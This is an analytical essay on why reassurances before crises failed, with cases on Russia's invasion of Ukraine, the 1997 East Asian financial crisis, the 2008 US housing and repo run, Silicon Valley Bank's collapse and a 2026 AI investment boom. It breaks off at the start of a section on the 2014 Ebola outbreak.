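By October 2021, according to Gustafson and colleagues, American intelligence had penetrated Russia's political and military leadership and obtained "extraordinary detail" on its plans. American officials thought a major attack was likely and knew that the Russians believed they could take Kyiv in 72 hours. OPB's *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (2022) recounts that President Biden sent the CIA director to Moscow to tell the Kremlin what the United States had seen. Former intelligence officials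 told The Intercept (2022) that they doubted the Americans could read Putin's messages. They thought it more likely that the United States had intercepted messages from other people in the government and army, since many people had to know about an invasion this large.

The number of Russian troops in place could not have justified the early warnings of an invasion. In December 2021 American officials put the force at 70,000, while Ukrainian sources had counted as many as 80,000 during that spring's build-up, which ended without a war. But the Americans also forecast that the force could grow to 175,000, in 100 battalion groups, and be capable of attacking early in 2022. Because they had seen the plan, they could expect the other 105,000 troops to arrive later, rather than take their absence as evidence against an invasion. By 12 February the Center for Defense Strategies had counted 87 battalion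 groups.

The Americans knew of a Russian plan, but for a long time they did not claim that Putin had decided to carry it out. The national security adviser said in December that Putin had not decided, and Biden did not say he was convinced until the last week. In the meantime, much of the case for expecting an invasion rested on physical evidence. British officials noticed that important units and large stocks of ammunition had stayed in Belarus after an exercise in September. Then the Russians moved blood supplies to the border. Donated blood keeps for only a few weeks, so an army that is bluffing has little reason to send it.

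Analysts without secret sources also had reason to worry. *Russia's Gamble in Ukraine*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, used satellite images of the same build-up. It described an invasion force on three sides of Ukraine that posed an "imminent threat", and sketched an advance on Kyiv from Belarus. It listed this among several options, including pulling back, and did not call it the most likely. Estonia's foreign intelligence service used the same kind of evidence to judge that Russia would be ready for a full-scale operation from the second half of February, after which "only a political decision is required". The service had asked when the gaps in Russia's preparations would close, and its estimate was right almost to the week.

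American officials warned that Russia might invade on 20 January and then on 16 February, but it did not invade on either date. Each false alarm gave sceptics some reason to discount the next warning.

### Why other governments doubted it

For *Blinded by Bias* (2025), Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues interviewed 44 senior officials from NATO headquarters and five member states. They classify twelve allies, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, as not considering a full invasion highly likely until just before it began. The allies that did expect one were mostly English-speaking countries or Russia's neighbours.

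*The Effect of Psychological Biases* quotes several officials, few of whom mention a shortage of troops. A former American defence official says that most of NATO saw the build-up as a "coercive play" and expected at most a grab for the Donbas. Russia had held large exercises in the region for years, and a Dutch military official remembers that this one "looked like a normal buildup". French officials remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 and suspected that Washington was pushing them into a confrontation. A German official says that "the blood bags should have been a clearer message", but that people who didn't want to see an attack coming overlooked the signs.

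These are the recollections of people explaining a mistake, and Sweijs and colleagues do not measure how much each bias contributed. Some of the doubt was reasonable at first, because a build-up in spring 2021 had ended without an invasion and another one was only weak evidence of war. By February the evidence was much stronger, but many officials had still not changed their minds. In Ukrinform's *All Western intelligence agencies underestimate Ukrainian resistance*, a former vice president of Germany's foreign intelligence service recalls that most European services expected a regional attack at most. According to Bagnet's *22 лютого 2022 року у Гаазі топчиновники обговорювали можливий напад*, on 22 February senior Dutch officials discussed a possible attack but still did not believe Russia would invade.

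French military intelligence had followed the build-up closely. It thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options, and it expected Russia to wait for better weather before any attack. It changed its mind on the evening before the invasion, after allies passed it more intelligence.

It is harder to separate what officials in Kyiv believed from what they thought it wise to say. President Zelensky wanted to prevent panic, and officials put the economic cost of the scare at over $15 billion. The Center for Defense Strategies had urged Ukrainians to stay calm because it thought Russia was trying to frighten them. But Zelensky later said "we thought these were threats", and his commander-in-chief had pressed for faster mobilisation than political leaders would allow.

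### Right about the battle

Russia failed to take Kyiv, and the Center had judged the military question better than many of the people who correctly predicted the invasion. It had expected huge losses, armoured vehicles struggling in the mud, and a city too large and hostile to hold. The Americans had thought that Kyiv "could easily fall", and the secretary of Ukraine's security council remembers hearing that the country would last four or five days. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War* describes the leading experts' judgments of the two armies as "wildly at variance with reality".

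That counts in its favour, although it isn't clear that the Russian force failed because it was too small. Ukrainian planners had regarded the troops north of Kyiv as a diversion, too few to isolate and capture the city, and had concentrated their own forces in the Donbas. As a result, Russia at first outnumbered the defenders north of Kyiv by 12 to 1. Gustafson and colleagues attribute much of the failure to bad planning. The Russians did not destroy Ukraine's air defences, kept sending airborne troops into a costly fight for Hostomel airport near Kyiv, and had prepared supplies for only about four days. The same number of troops with a better plan might have got further.

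The planners' mistake shows that this kind of reassurance can do harm. Because they judged the northern force too small for the job, they left Kyiv more exposed to it. To its credit, the Center asked for Kyiv's defences to have the highest priority even though it called the attack unlikely.

Suppose, though, that the analysts were entirely right about the battle. To get from there to "Russia will not invade" takes two more steps:

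1. An invasion with these forces would fail.
2. Putin knows that it would fail.
3. Putin will not order an attack that he knows would fail.

The Center had good evidence for the first step of its argument but hardly any for the second. Putin and his commanders thought Ukraine would not fight, just as it mostly had not in 2014, and some Russian soldiers packed dress uniforms for a victory parade. Polianskii argues in *Inside Vladimir Putin's Hall of Mirrors* that the Russian elite also expected the West's response to be minimal and mostly rhetorical. If so, the sanctions and isolation that the Center had counted among the reasons against an invasion would have mattered much less to Moscow.

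These beliefs also affected how many troops Putin thought he needed. An army needs several hundred thousand soldiers to conquer a large country that resists, and far fewer to occupy one that gives up in three days. The Center had estimated what Russia would need if Ukraine resisted, as it did, but Putin had assembled a force for the quick surrender he expected. Unlike Sadat in 1973, he attacked because he expected to win easily.

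Putin underestimated Ukrainian resistance, which made the invasion more likely and also caused it to fail. So an analyst who finds that an attack would go badly should ask whether the attacker can see why. If he can't, the finding offers very little reassurance. The American report that the Russians expected to take Kyiv in 72 hours was valuable because it showed how the war looked from Moscow, even though the expectation was false. There was also public evidence in Putin's July 2021 essay, which argued that Russians and Ukrainians were "one people" and which the Russian army had made its soldiers read.

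## The East Asian financial crisis of 1997

In 1996 and early 1997 most lenders and officials thought a severe financial crisis in East Asia was unlikely, partly because governments there were not running the deficits that had preceded earlier crises, notably in Latin America in the 1980s. Economists based their list of preconditions on a mathematical theory of why deficits bring currencies down, as well as on past cases.

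Thailand gave up its fixed exchange rate on 2 July 1997. By the end of the year Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea had agreed emergency loans with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and the crisis had also hit Malaysia and the Philippines. In June 1997 forecasters expected these five economies to grow by about 7% in 1998. A year later, forecasters expected them to shrink by 5% (Glick, 1998, *Thoughts on the Origins of the Asia Crisis*).

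### How a deficit brings down a currency

Many governments peg their currency, which means they promise to exchange it for dollars or another foreign currency at a fixed rate. A central bank can keep that promise only while it has foreign money to sell, known as its reserves. Krugman (1979) modelled how the promise fails when a government keeps spending more than it collects:

1. The central bank creates money to cover the government's deficit.
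2. People don't want to hold all the new money, so they exchange some of it for dollars, and reserves fall.
3. Investors see that the reserves will run out and that the currency will then lose value.
4. Each investor tries to sell the currency before the others do.
5. When reserves have fallen to a critical level, investors buy up everything that is left in one rush, and the peg collapses.

Economists call the last step a speculative attack. Suppose a central bank has $20 billion in reserves and loses $4 billion a year. The reserves could last five years, but anyone still holding the currency when they ran out would lose money. Investors therefore try to sell before one another, and the attack comes as soon as it can succeed. That might be in the third year, with $10 billion left. The crisis looks sudden even though its cause has been building for years.

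In this model, a budget deficit is a necessary condition for a currency crisis. A government that balances its budget doesn't need to print money, so its reserves don't drain and its peg holds.

Britain's exit from the European system of pegged currencies in 1992 happened differently, and economists describe it with a second generation of models. In these models, the government can defend the peg but may decide that doing so causes too much harm, because it requires raising interest rates when unemployment is already high. If investors expect the government to give in, they demand still higher rates, which increases the harm and makes the government more likely to give in. Maurice Obstfeld, who developed much of this theory, had argued in *Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises* that a peg that could have lasted permanently may break down because people expect it to. Krugman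 accepted that this was possible but argued in 1996 that it would be rare.

An analyst who knew both generations of models would have checked East Asia for deficits, rapid money creation, inflation, falling reserves and high unemployment.

### What the figures showed

*The Onset of the East Asian Financial Crisis* (Radelet and Sachs 2000) reports that Thailand's central government ran a surplus every year from 1990 to 1996, averaging 3% of GDP, and that Indonesia's ran one every year but 1992. Korea's budget ranged from a deficit of 1.6% of GDP to a surplus of 0.6%, and was almost exactly balanced in 1996. Inflation stayed below 10% across the region throughout the decade. Thailand reported reserves of $38.6 billion at the end of 1996, enough to pay for seven months of imports. None of the countries had substantial unemployment, so their governments had little to gain from abandoning a peg.

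Other figures were more worrying. All five countries were importing more than they exported and borrowing abroad to pay for the difference. This gap, called the current account deficit, reached 8% of GDP in Thailand in 1996. Export growth in the five countries fell from about 25% in 1995 to 7% in 1996, partly because their currencies were tied to a rising dollar. But according to Glick, analysts regarded the current account deficits as "benign" because governments weren't causing them and the borrowed money was paying for investment rather than consumption.

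### Reassurance before the event

In July 1996 the IMF's executive board praised Thailand's "consistent record of sound macroeconomic fundamentals", though it noted that the country's short-term debt was somewhat high. In November the board praised Korea's "enviable fiscal record". That month Michel Camdessus, the head of the IMF, told a conference in Jakarta that the region's success rested on careful budgets. Camdessus (1996), in *Sustaining Macroeconomic Performance in the ASEAN Countries*, also counted it in the region's favour that its deficits came from the private sector rather than from government spending.

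IMF economists had tested part of this. Ostry (1997), in *Current Account Imbalances in ASEAN Countries*, used a model of how much a country should borrow to keep its consumption steady. He found that excessive private consumption explained little of the widening deficits in five South-East Asian countries, but still thought it wise to reduce the deficits. *Overview*, by Hicklin, Robinson and Singh, summarises this paper and others written for the Jakarta conference, including one that found no sign that the region's exchange rates were out of line. Both papers used data that stopped in 1994, before the dollar's rise made the pegged currencies expensive.

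People with money at stake were at least as confident. Radelet and Sachs found that the two main rating agencies did not change their long-term ratings of these governments in 1996 or the first half of 1997, except to upgrade the Philippines. At the end of 1996, the Thai government paid only 0.43 percentage points more than the American government to borrow. Foreign banks increased their lending to the five countries by 24% that year. A member of the German central bank's board told Radelet and Sachs that when he asked German banks why they had lent so much to Korea in 1997, several replied that Korea had just joined the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

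Some of the public reassurance was tactical, as it may have been in Kyiv in 2022. The IMF's official history describes two years of private warnings to Thailand. On 7 February 1997 Stanley Fischer, the IMF's second-in-command, wrote to urge the Thais to devalue at once. A month later Camdessus, who did not want to encourage speculators, told reporters that he saw no reason "for this crisis to develop further". So his public statements are poor evidence of what the IMF thought about Thailand.

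They are better evidence about what it thought might follow. The private warnings were mostly about the exchange rate and economic overheating, with little about the banks before 1997. Soon after the Thai baht fell, the Mail & Guardian reported Fischer saying that a country growing at 8% a year could slow down without social problems like Mexico's, and that he was "quite confident" in Indonesia's authorities. He was already more pessimistic in private, telling other economists at a conference in Cambridge in early July that the crisis was South-East Asian and not merely Thai.

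In his Jakarta speech, Camdessus also warned that lenders could suddenly withdraw short-term money and that weak banks could make this worse, which is close to what happened. But he expected policymakers to deal with the danger in time, and one of his main recommendations was to tighten budgets further.

### The route the crisis took

Foreign capital flowing into the region rose from an average of 1.4% of GDP in the late 1980s to 6.7% between 1990 and 1996. The borrowers were companies and banks, and in most of the countries governments borrowed very little of the money. Much of it came as short-term loans in dollars. Borrowers rarely insured themselves against a fall in their own currency, because their governments had promised to keep the exchange rate stable.

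Thailand's finance companies were especially exposed because they borrowed short-term in dollars and lent long-term in baht, often to property developers. According to the IMF's history, higher interest rates, a fall in property prices or a fall in the baht could each have bankrupted a number of them.

Property prices fell first. In February 1997 a large developer, Somprasong Land, failed to pay its foreign debts. Over the next six months Thailand's central bank lent about $8 billion to struggling financial firms while defending the baht. It signed contracts to deliver dollars later rather than simply selling them, so its published reserves hardly moved. By late June it had promised to deliver roughly as many dollars as it held. The contracts hid the fall in reserves, which was one of the signs in Krugman's 1979 model. IMF officials, who did not know about the contracts, had concluded in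 April that the crisis was over.

In late June the government withdrew its support from Finance One, a major finance company, after months of insisting that it was sound. Foreign lenders left faster, and within days the baht was floating.

From then on, each withdrawal by lenders led to more. Companies that could not renew their dollar loans had to buy dollars to repay them, which pushed their currencies down. Each fall increased the debts, in local currency, of everyone else who owed dollars. In August 1997 the investment bank Goldman Sachs expected a dollar to cost 2,500 Indonesian rupiah three months later. By 29 October it cost 3,610, so a company that owed $10 million needed 36 billion rupiah to repay it instead of 25 billion. Companies failed, the banks that had lent to them weakened, and foreign lenders had more reason to leave. Private investors put a net $93 billion into the five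 countries in 1996 and took out a net $12 billion in 1997, a swing worth 11% of the countries' combined GDP.

Indonesia is the strongest counterexample to relying on the usual warning signs. It had the smallest current account deficit of the five, four years of budget surpluses and only modest growth in bank credit. When its currency came under pressure, it let the currency float instead of using up its reserves to defend it. Yet by early 1998 it was the worst affected. Some of the damage came from later events that nobody could have predicted from the 1996 figures. In November 1997 the government closed 16 banks under its IMF programme, without insuring deposits at the others, and by the end of the month two thirds of the country's banks had faced runs. Then President Suharto fell ill with no clear successor.

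The old model also influenced the response to the crisis. The IMF at first asked each borrowing country to run a budget surplus of 1% of GDP. Radelet and Sachs argue that this deepened the slump for no clear purpose, since government overspending had not caused it. The IMF soon relaxed the targets for Indonesia and Korea.

### A third generation of models

In January 1998, Krugman wrote in *What Happened to Asia?* that none of the conditions in models like his own from 1979 seemed to have been present. He proposed that the trouble had begun with banks and finance companies whose lenders expected the government to rescue them. In his example, an owner has raised $100 million this way and put in none of his own money. A safe investment will return $107 million. A risky one is equally likely to return $120 million or $80 million, so on average it earns nothing. But the owner keeps any gain and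 can walk away from a loss. He therefore chooses the risky investment, which is worth $10 million to him on average, over the safe one, which is worth $7 million.

When many such owners compete for the same land, they bid up its price to what it would be worth if everything went well. High prices make them all look solvent. When prices drop, some of them fail, which pushes prices down further and exposes others.

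If this account is right, the deficit that seemed to be missing did exist, because a government that will have to rescue its banks has a debt that doesn't appear in its budget. Glick makes this point and adds that including promises to rescue banks would have made most Asian budgets look much worse. In that case, the analysts had the right precondition but measured it badly.

Radelet and Sachs think this explains only part of the crisis. About half of the foreign bank loans, and almost all of the investment in shares and direct ownership, went to companies outside banking that could not count on a rescue. They describe the crisis mainly as a panic, like a run on a bank. When a borrower's short-term debts exceed the cash it can raise quickly, and nobody is ready to lend in an emergency, each lender has reason to pull out if the others do, even though all of them might have been willing to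 stay together.

Krugman came to accept much of this view. In *Balance Sheets, the Transfer Problem, and Financial Crises*, Krugman (1999) points out that investments with no guarantee had also boomed, and that most of the bad loans were a result of the crisis. His new model starts with a loss of confidence, which can make a healthy economy collapse. When foreign lenders leave, a country can no longer import more than it exports. Thailand, for example, had to turn its large current account deficit of 1996 into a surplus of 8% of GDP in 1998. A country can do that through a much weaker currency or a deep recession. A weaker currency increases companies' dollar debts in local currency, and a recession cuts their sales. Either can leave companies too weak to invest, which justifies the lenders' fears. Krugman also conceded an earlier dispute about self-fulfilling crises, writing "I was wrong;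 Maury Obstfeld was right".

*From Asian Miracle to Asian Crisis* (Corbett, Irwin and Vines, 1999) combines the two explanations. In its model, a government can afford its promises to rescue banks as long as lenders trust it and charge low interest. If lenders begin to doubt the government, they charge higher interest, the promises cost more, and the government may have to break them. A falling currency makes this worse by raising the cost of rescuing anyone who owes dollars.

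Corbett and colleagues also argue that the region's success created its vulnerability. Sound economic policies made investment seem safer, and the pegs made it seem safe to borrow in dollars. If so, the good figures not only failed to rule out this kind of crisis but also attracted the loans that made it possible.

The earlier models could still be right about the crises they described. Krugman thinks a weak government's need to print money did set off Russia's crisis in 1998. Balanced budgets in Asia were therefore good evidence against a crisis with that cause, and would have justified some reassurance. But it was a mistake to treat them as evidence against financial crises in general. Krugman wrote in 1998 that any model of the Asian crisis would also miss crucial features of the next crisis.

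### Whether Mexico had already shown the way

One could object that this route was not new, because Mexico had been through something similar less than three years earlier. Its government devalued the peso in December 1994, and investors then refused to renew $28 billion of short-term debt linked to the dollar. Mexico avoided default only with emergency loans of up to $50 billion. Berg and Pattillo quote Sachs saying in 1997 that Thailand's crisis had "the same hallmarks", including an overvalued currency and a boom in bank lending.

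The figures from Radelet and Sachs support much of this objection:

| | Mexico, 1994 | Thailand | Korea | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget balance, % of GDP (Asia: 1996) | −0.7 | +2.3 | −0.1 | +1.2 |
| Short-term debt to foreign banks, as a multiple of reserves (June 1994; Asia: June 1997) | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Public sector's share of debt to foreign banks (end of 1994; Asia: mid-1997) | 39% | 3% | 4% | 11% |

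Mexico's budget had been close to balance too. By 1996, observers had seen a severe currency crisis without a large budget deficit, so the absence of such deficits should have been less reassuring than it was in the 1980s.

Many analysts drew a new list of preconditions from Mexico's crisis. Mexicans had borrowed to consume, their savings had fallen, and their currency had become very expensive. *East Asia Is Not Mexico* (Kregel 1998) contrasts this with Asia, where households saved a great deal and countries had borrowed mainly to invest. Ostry's test of whether consumption explained the Asian deficits was in effect a test for Mexico's problem, and he was largely right that Asia did not have it. But borrowers who had put short-term dollar loans into office blocks could not easily repay them the next month. In both crises, short-term foreign debts were larger than reserves. The Mexican government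 had owed much of that debt, while in Asia private borrowers owed nearly all of it, so anyone watching public finances would have missed the Asian debt.

Some people did warn of trouble. The Korean economist Yung Chul Park wrote in 1996 that a crisis was possible. Krugman had pointed out that South-East Asia's current account deficits were as large as Latin America's in 1994, and Radelet had raised concerns about Indonesia's short-term debt in 1995. Thai share prices fell by 40% in 1996, so investors there were plainly worried. But Krugman says that even the pessimists, himself included, expected an ordinary devaluation and at most a modest downturn. The objection that the crisis was foreseeable is therefore persuasive about Thailand, where the IMF did foresee a currency crisis, but much weaker about the collapse of the whole region.

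Economists building formal warning systems had also missed the common feature. Berg and Pattillo note that none of the pre-crisis models measured short-term foreign debt against reserves. One of the three they tested looked at the make-up of foreign debt, and another compared reserves with the domestic money supply, but neither measure shows whether a country could pay its foreign lenders if they all withdrew at once.

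Adding that measure would have helped less than it might seem. Radelet and Sachs list the ratio for 20 countries in June 1997. Eight had ratios above one, including Thailand, Korea and Indonesia, but also Argentina and South Africa, which had no such panic that year. Malaysia and the Philippines had ratios below one, and the crisis hit them anyway. If only the five East Asian countries count as crisis cases, the measure missed two of the five. A country with a ratio below one had a 17% chance of being among the five, compared with 25% for all 20 countries. These percentages are rough because one panic hit all five. Korea and Indonesia had also had ratios above 1.6 in 1994, but the panic that followed Mexico's devaluation did not spread to them.

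## American housing and banks, 2005 to 2023

In the summer of 2005, a television interviewer asked Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, what would happen if house prices fell substantially across the United States. Bernanke, who became chairman of the Federal Reserve the next year, called such a fall "a pretty unlikely possibility," explaining, "We've never had a decline in house prices on a nationwide basis," according to a transcript kept by CEPR, a Washington think tank. He expected prices to rise more slowly or level off, without taking the economy far from full employment.

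CEPR dates the interview to 1 July, and Wrightson, which has the same words, dates it to 30 June. Late July is more likely, because *Bernanke*, a blog post of 29 July by Calculated Risk (2005), quotes a Reuters report of the interview from that day. Reuters has "housing prices" where the transcripts have "house prices".

Bernanke's "never" was too strong, since house prices had fallen in the Depression of the 1930s. Even seventy years without a nationwide fall would have justified only moderate confidence, because Laplace's rule then gives about a 7% chance of one in the next five years. Bernanke told Congress in October 2005 that prices had risen by nearly 25% in two years, and a long run of ordinary years is weak evidence about what follows a rise like that. Prices began to fall nationwide within about two years of the interview, and eventually fell by more than a fifth.

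In a statement printed by the Journal of Accountancy, Alan Greenspan, who ran the Federal Reserve in 2005, saw "signs of froth" in some local housing markets but thought that price declines would probably not do much harm to the wider economy. Earlier declines in a single region had hurt the banks that lent there. Greenspan pointed out that banks now operated nationwide and that lenders had securitized many mortgages (bundled them into bonds and sold them to investors), so a local slump was less likely to cripple lending.

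He was right that this precondition had largely disappeared. But the crisis of 2007 and 2008 spread through the securitized bonds, which he had considered a protection.

### A run where no deposit was insured

A second reassurance was that deposit insurance had ended bank panics. The United States began insuring deposits in the 1930s and then went more than seventy years without a nationwide panic. Insurance could explain this record, because an insured customer has no reason to join a run on a bank. The record and the explanation together were good evidence that insured deposits were unlikely to cause a panic.

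Large investors, however, had far more cash than the insurance covered, and they had put it elsewhere. *Regulating the Shadow Banking System* (Gorton and Metrick, 2010) describes how changes in law and regulation helped a second banking system grow outside the insured one. Money-market funds took savings that households would once have kept in banks. Securitization moved loans off banks' books, and repurchase agreements, or repos, let firms use the securitized bonds almost as money.

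In a repo, an investor lends cash, often overnight, and receives bonds as security. NBER's *The Repo Market and the Start of the Financial Crisis* (2009) compares the loan to a deposit, because the lender earns interest and can ask for the money back almost at once. Bankruptcy law made the loan more like a deposit by letting the lender sell the bonds immediately if the borrower failed, instead of waiting with the other creditors.

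The lender also asks for bonds worth a little more than the loan. The difference is the haircut, and a run on repo happens largely through haircuts:

1. A firm holds $100 million of bonds. With a 2% haircut it borrows $98 million against them and puts in $2 million of its own.
2. Lenders become nervous about the bonds, or about the firm, and raise the haircut to 10%.
3. The firm's $2 million now supports only $20 million of bonds. Unless it can find new money by the next day, it has to sell the other $80 million.
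4. Other firms are selling too, so prices fall. A fall of 2% wipes out the firm's own stake.
5. Lower prices make lenders more nervous, and they raise haircuts again.

As in East Asia in 1997, each lender has good reason to leave before the others.

Gorton and Metrick, in *Securitized Banking and the Run on Repo*, used prices for hundreds of securitized bonds to trace how trouble spread from risky mortgages to markets unconnected to housing. The cost of repo borrowing moved closely with a measure of banks' fear that other banks would fail. Haircuts rose as bond prices fell, and they argue that this left the American banking system "effectively insolvent" for the first time since the Depression.

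Repo lending had become a substitute for the uninsured deposits of earlier panics. Bernanke later called the crisis "an old-fashioned run in new clothes" (quoted in Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues' study of financial crises). Supervisors were also poorly placed to foresee the run. Gorton, Metrick and Ross (2020) found in *Who Ran on Repo?* that many of the lenders were lightly regulated or unregulated cash pools, so data from regulated institutions alone would have missed the most important parts of the run.

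*The Run on Repo and the Fed's Response* (Gorton, Laarits and Metrick, 2018) acknowledges that economists still disagree about how much of the crisis to blame on repo. But the reassurance fails even if repo played a smaller part, because deposit insurance covered only some deposits, and depositors ran as well. Washington Mutual, a large savings bank, lost about $19 billion in deposits in 16 days in 2008.

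### A known warning sign

In 1996, East Asian governments lacked the deficits that economists had learned to look for. In the United States a recognised precondition was present, but officials took reassurance from other things.

In *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues count a country as overheated when its household debt growth over three years is in the top fifth of their sample and its house price growth is in the top third. The sample covers 42 countries since 1950. The United States met both conditions from 2002 to 2006. After also allowing for overheating in other countries, they put the chance of an American crisis within three years at 31% in 2002 and 51% in 2006.

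They calculated those figures long afterwards, but their main results hold without the data from 2008 on. The idea was also available at the time. A 2002 study by Borio and Lowe, which they cite, found that rapid growth in credit and asset prices had predicted banking crises in 34 countries between 1970 and 1999.

In the interview, Bernanke attributed the rise in house prices to growth, jobs, incomes, low mortgage rates, a growing population of buyers and a limited supply of houses in some places. These factors were real and could account for some of the increase. But they did not determine whether borrowers and lenders would survive a fall in prices, which depended on conditions he had not listed.

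He did much the same in 2007, when borrowers with poor credit histories were already falling behind on subprime mortgages. In March he told Congress that the effect on the broader economy and financial markets "seems likely to be contained". In May he noted that the vast majority of mortgages, even subprime ones, were still performing well. That was relevant to how much money lenders would lose, but much less relevant to whether repo lenders would still accept mortgage bonds as security the next morning.

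In fairness to the officials, the warning sign had been present since 2002 without a crisis. Even on the later estimates, a 2002 forecast of no crisis within three years was more likely to be right than wrong, and it was right. By 2006 the odds of a crisis were about even. In 2005, a careful official could reasonably have declined to predict a crisis, but had no good grounds for calling one unlikely.

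### Silicon Valley Bank

After 2008 regulators made banks hold more capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors in California, had plenty of it by the usual measure. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as its customers deposited the money they were raising from investors. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, part of the central bank's own review of the failure, compares it with other large American banks at the end of 2022:

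| | Silicon Valley Bank | Large banks |
|---|---|---|
| Capital, % of risk-weighted assets | 12 | 10 |
| Loans, % of assets | 35 | 58 |
| Securities, % of assets | 55 | 25 |
| Uninsured deposits, % of deposits | 94 | 41 |

The bank looked safer than its peers in the first two rows because it had more capital and fewer loans that could go bad. The last two rows describe how it failed.

Many of the bank's securities were mortgage bonds issued by the government or its agencies, so there was little risk of default. But a bond paying 1.5% a year loses value when new bonds pay 4%. The bonds that the bank planned to hold to maturity had an average duration of 6.2 years, so each percentage-point rise in interest rates cut their value by about 6%, or more than $5 billion on roughly $91 billion of bonds. Accounting rules let the bank keep valuing these bonds at what it had paid, as long as it didn't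 sell any.

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022. The bank's customers were raising less money and spending more, so its deposits fell. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold $21 billion of other securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, for a total of about 85% of its deposits. Regulators closed it that morning. Washington Mutual had lost a little over $1 billion in deposits a day during its 2008 run, so this run was more than thirty times as fast.

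Until 2021, Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were mostly watching for bad loans. Their letter of May 2021 contained two formal findings, on credit risk and on how the bank reviewed its loans. They rated its liquidity, or ability to meet withdrawals, as strong. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* explains that growing deposits and securities with low credit risk seemed to address the danger. One standard measure counted "core" deposits as stable funding. It excluded brokered deposits and large fixed-term deposits from this category but included large uninsured current accounts, so the deposits most likely to be withdrawn in a run counted as the most dependable.

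A more experienced team took over supervision of Silicon Valley Bank in late 2021 and issued six findings about liquidity that November. Examiners noted weaknesses in how the bank handled interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but made no formal finding about them until November 2022. The Federal Reserve's inspector general also concluded that supervisors had failed to scrutinise how rising rates would affect the bank's investments, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Watchdog report finds flaws in Fed’s supervision of SVB* (2023). Yet in February 2023 staff briefed the Federal Reserve's governors on banks with large unrealised losses and used Silicon Valley Bank as an example. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* finds that staff had identified the rate and liquidity problems and reported them to their superiors, but had not considered that deposits might leave very fast.

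By then the supervisors had identified the right problems but misjudged their size. The bank's own stress test at the end of August 2022 showed that it would be about $18 billion short of what it needed over 30 days of trouble. Even that test assumed that depositors would withdraw much of their money only after the first month. The bank also improved its results by changing its assumptions. In April 2022 it began assuming that depositors would stay longer, which reduced its measured interest-rate risk without any change in its assets. In October it cut its modelled need for cash by about $13 billion, again by changing its assumptions.

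No part of this route to failure was new. Rising interest rates had ruined many American savings and loan associations in the early 1980s, and uninsured depositors had always had a reason to run. Investors were not much more alert than the supervisors. On 1 March 2023, 23 of the 24 stock analysts who covered the bank rated it a "buy" or a "hold".

### The AI investment boom in 2026

In November 2026, technology companies were spending enormous sums on data centres, and many people feared that the revenue would disappoint. Jason Furman, who like Bernanke had chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, argued in *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* (2026) that a collapse in AI investment probably would not become a crisis like that of 2008. He accepted that investors might lose a lot of money, but thought the financial system was unlikely to amplify those losses as it had in 2008, because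 most of the mechanisms that did so then were missing.

In 2007 the firms holding the risky assets had total assets of 30 to 40 times their own money, or more, and financed long-term loans by borrowing overnight. The funds behind much of today's private lending have about one dollar of debt for each dollar of equity, and their debts fall due closer to when their loans are repaid. A firm with assets of 30 times its own money is ruined if those assets lose a little over 3% of their value, while a fund with equal debt and equity can lose half before its equity is gone. Furman adds that banks have more capital and that household debt has fallen from a peak of 98% of GDP to 66%.

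He also takes comfort from how worried everyone is. CoreWeave borrows to buy AI chips and rents them out. Its bonds yield about 15%, so its lenders know they might not be repaid. In 2006, investors thought that highly rated mortgage bonds were completely safe.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, had argued the opposite in June. Its *Progress and peril* (2026) names the sustainability of AI investment as one of the main pressures on the world economy. *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the BIS thought a bust could disrupt credit on a scale comparable to 2008. The BIS worried about circular financing, in which chipmakers buy stakes in AI companies that then buy their chips, and about borrowers pledging the same asset more than once. It warned that disappointing returns "could trigger a sudden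 pullback in financing" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

An earlier BIS article, *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, bears more directly on Furman's premise. It describes "shadow borrowing", in which separate entities borrow to build data centres and technology companies take on debt-like obligations that mostly stay off their balance sheets. Banks provide funding lines to these entities, and a bust could trigger guarantees. If the article is right, some of the leverage that seems to be missing may just be hard to see, like the dollars that Thailand's central bank had promised to deliver in 1997.

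Finance experts disagree about the circular deals too. In Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?*, Jonathan Parker of MIT argues that when chipmakers lend to their customers, the risk stays inside the industry and away from banks and pension funds. Darrell Duffie of Stanford thinks the feedback between funders and the companies they fund makes the system more fragile. Both could be right if the deals make a bust more likely but keep more of the losses within the industry.

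Furman's argument is better than the reassurances of 2005. He names a particular kind of crisis, explains what made it destructive and checks whether those conditions are present, including the short-term borrowing that Bernanke's list left out. If his measurements are right, a repeat of the repo run is much less likely. The BIS has described ways the measurements might be wrong, but has not shown that the hidden debts are large enough to matter.

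The nervousness of lenders is weaker evidence. Furman writes that complacency is at the heart of every financial crisis, which is itself a claim about a precondition. But by his own account, many people in 2006 worried about house prices while trusting the bonds that depended on them. High yields on CoreWeave's debt show that its direct lenders are alert to risk, but a bank that has promised a credit line to a data-centre entity may still think of it as safe.

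Furman also reports that the missing conditions are starting to appear. New borrowing paid for about 9% of the largest AI spenders' capital spending in 2024 and about a third in the year to mid-2026. He thinks the risks are still fairly small but growing, and has set up a public monitor to track them.

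## Ebola in West Africa and the United States in 2014

During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, health officials gave two reassurances. In April the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, pointed out that earlier outbreaks had been larger than the one in Guinea, which seemed to follow their pattern. The Guinea outbreak went on to become by far the largest on record. That summer, American officials said that a traveller might well bring Ebola to the United States but that it would not spread widely there, and they were right.

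Ebola spreads to people from animals, and then from person to person through blood, vomit and other body fluids. Symptoms can take up to 21 days to appear, and infected people aren't infectious until they have symptoms.

### A record of small outbreaks

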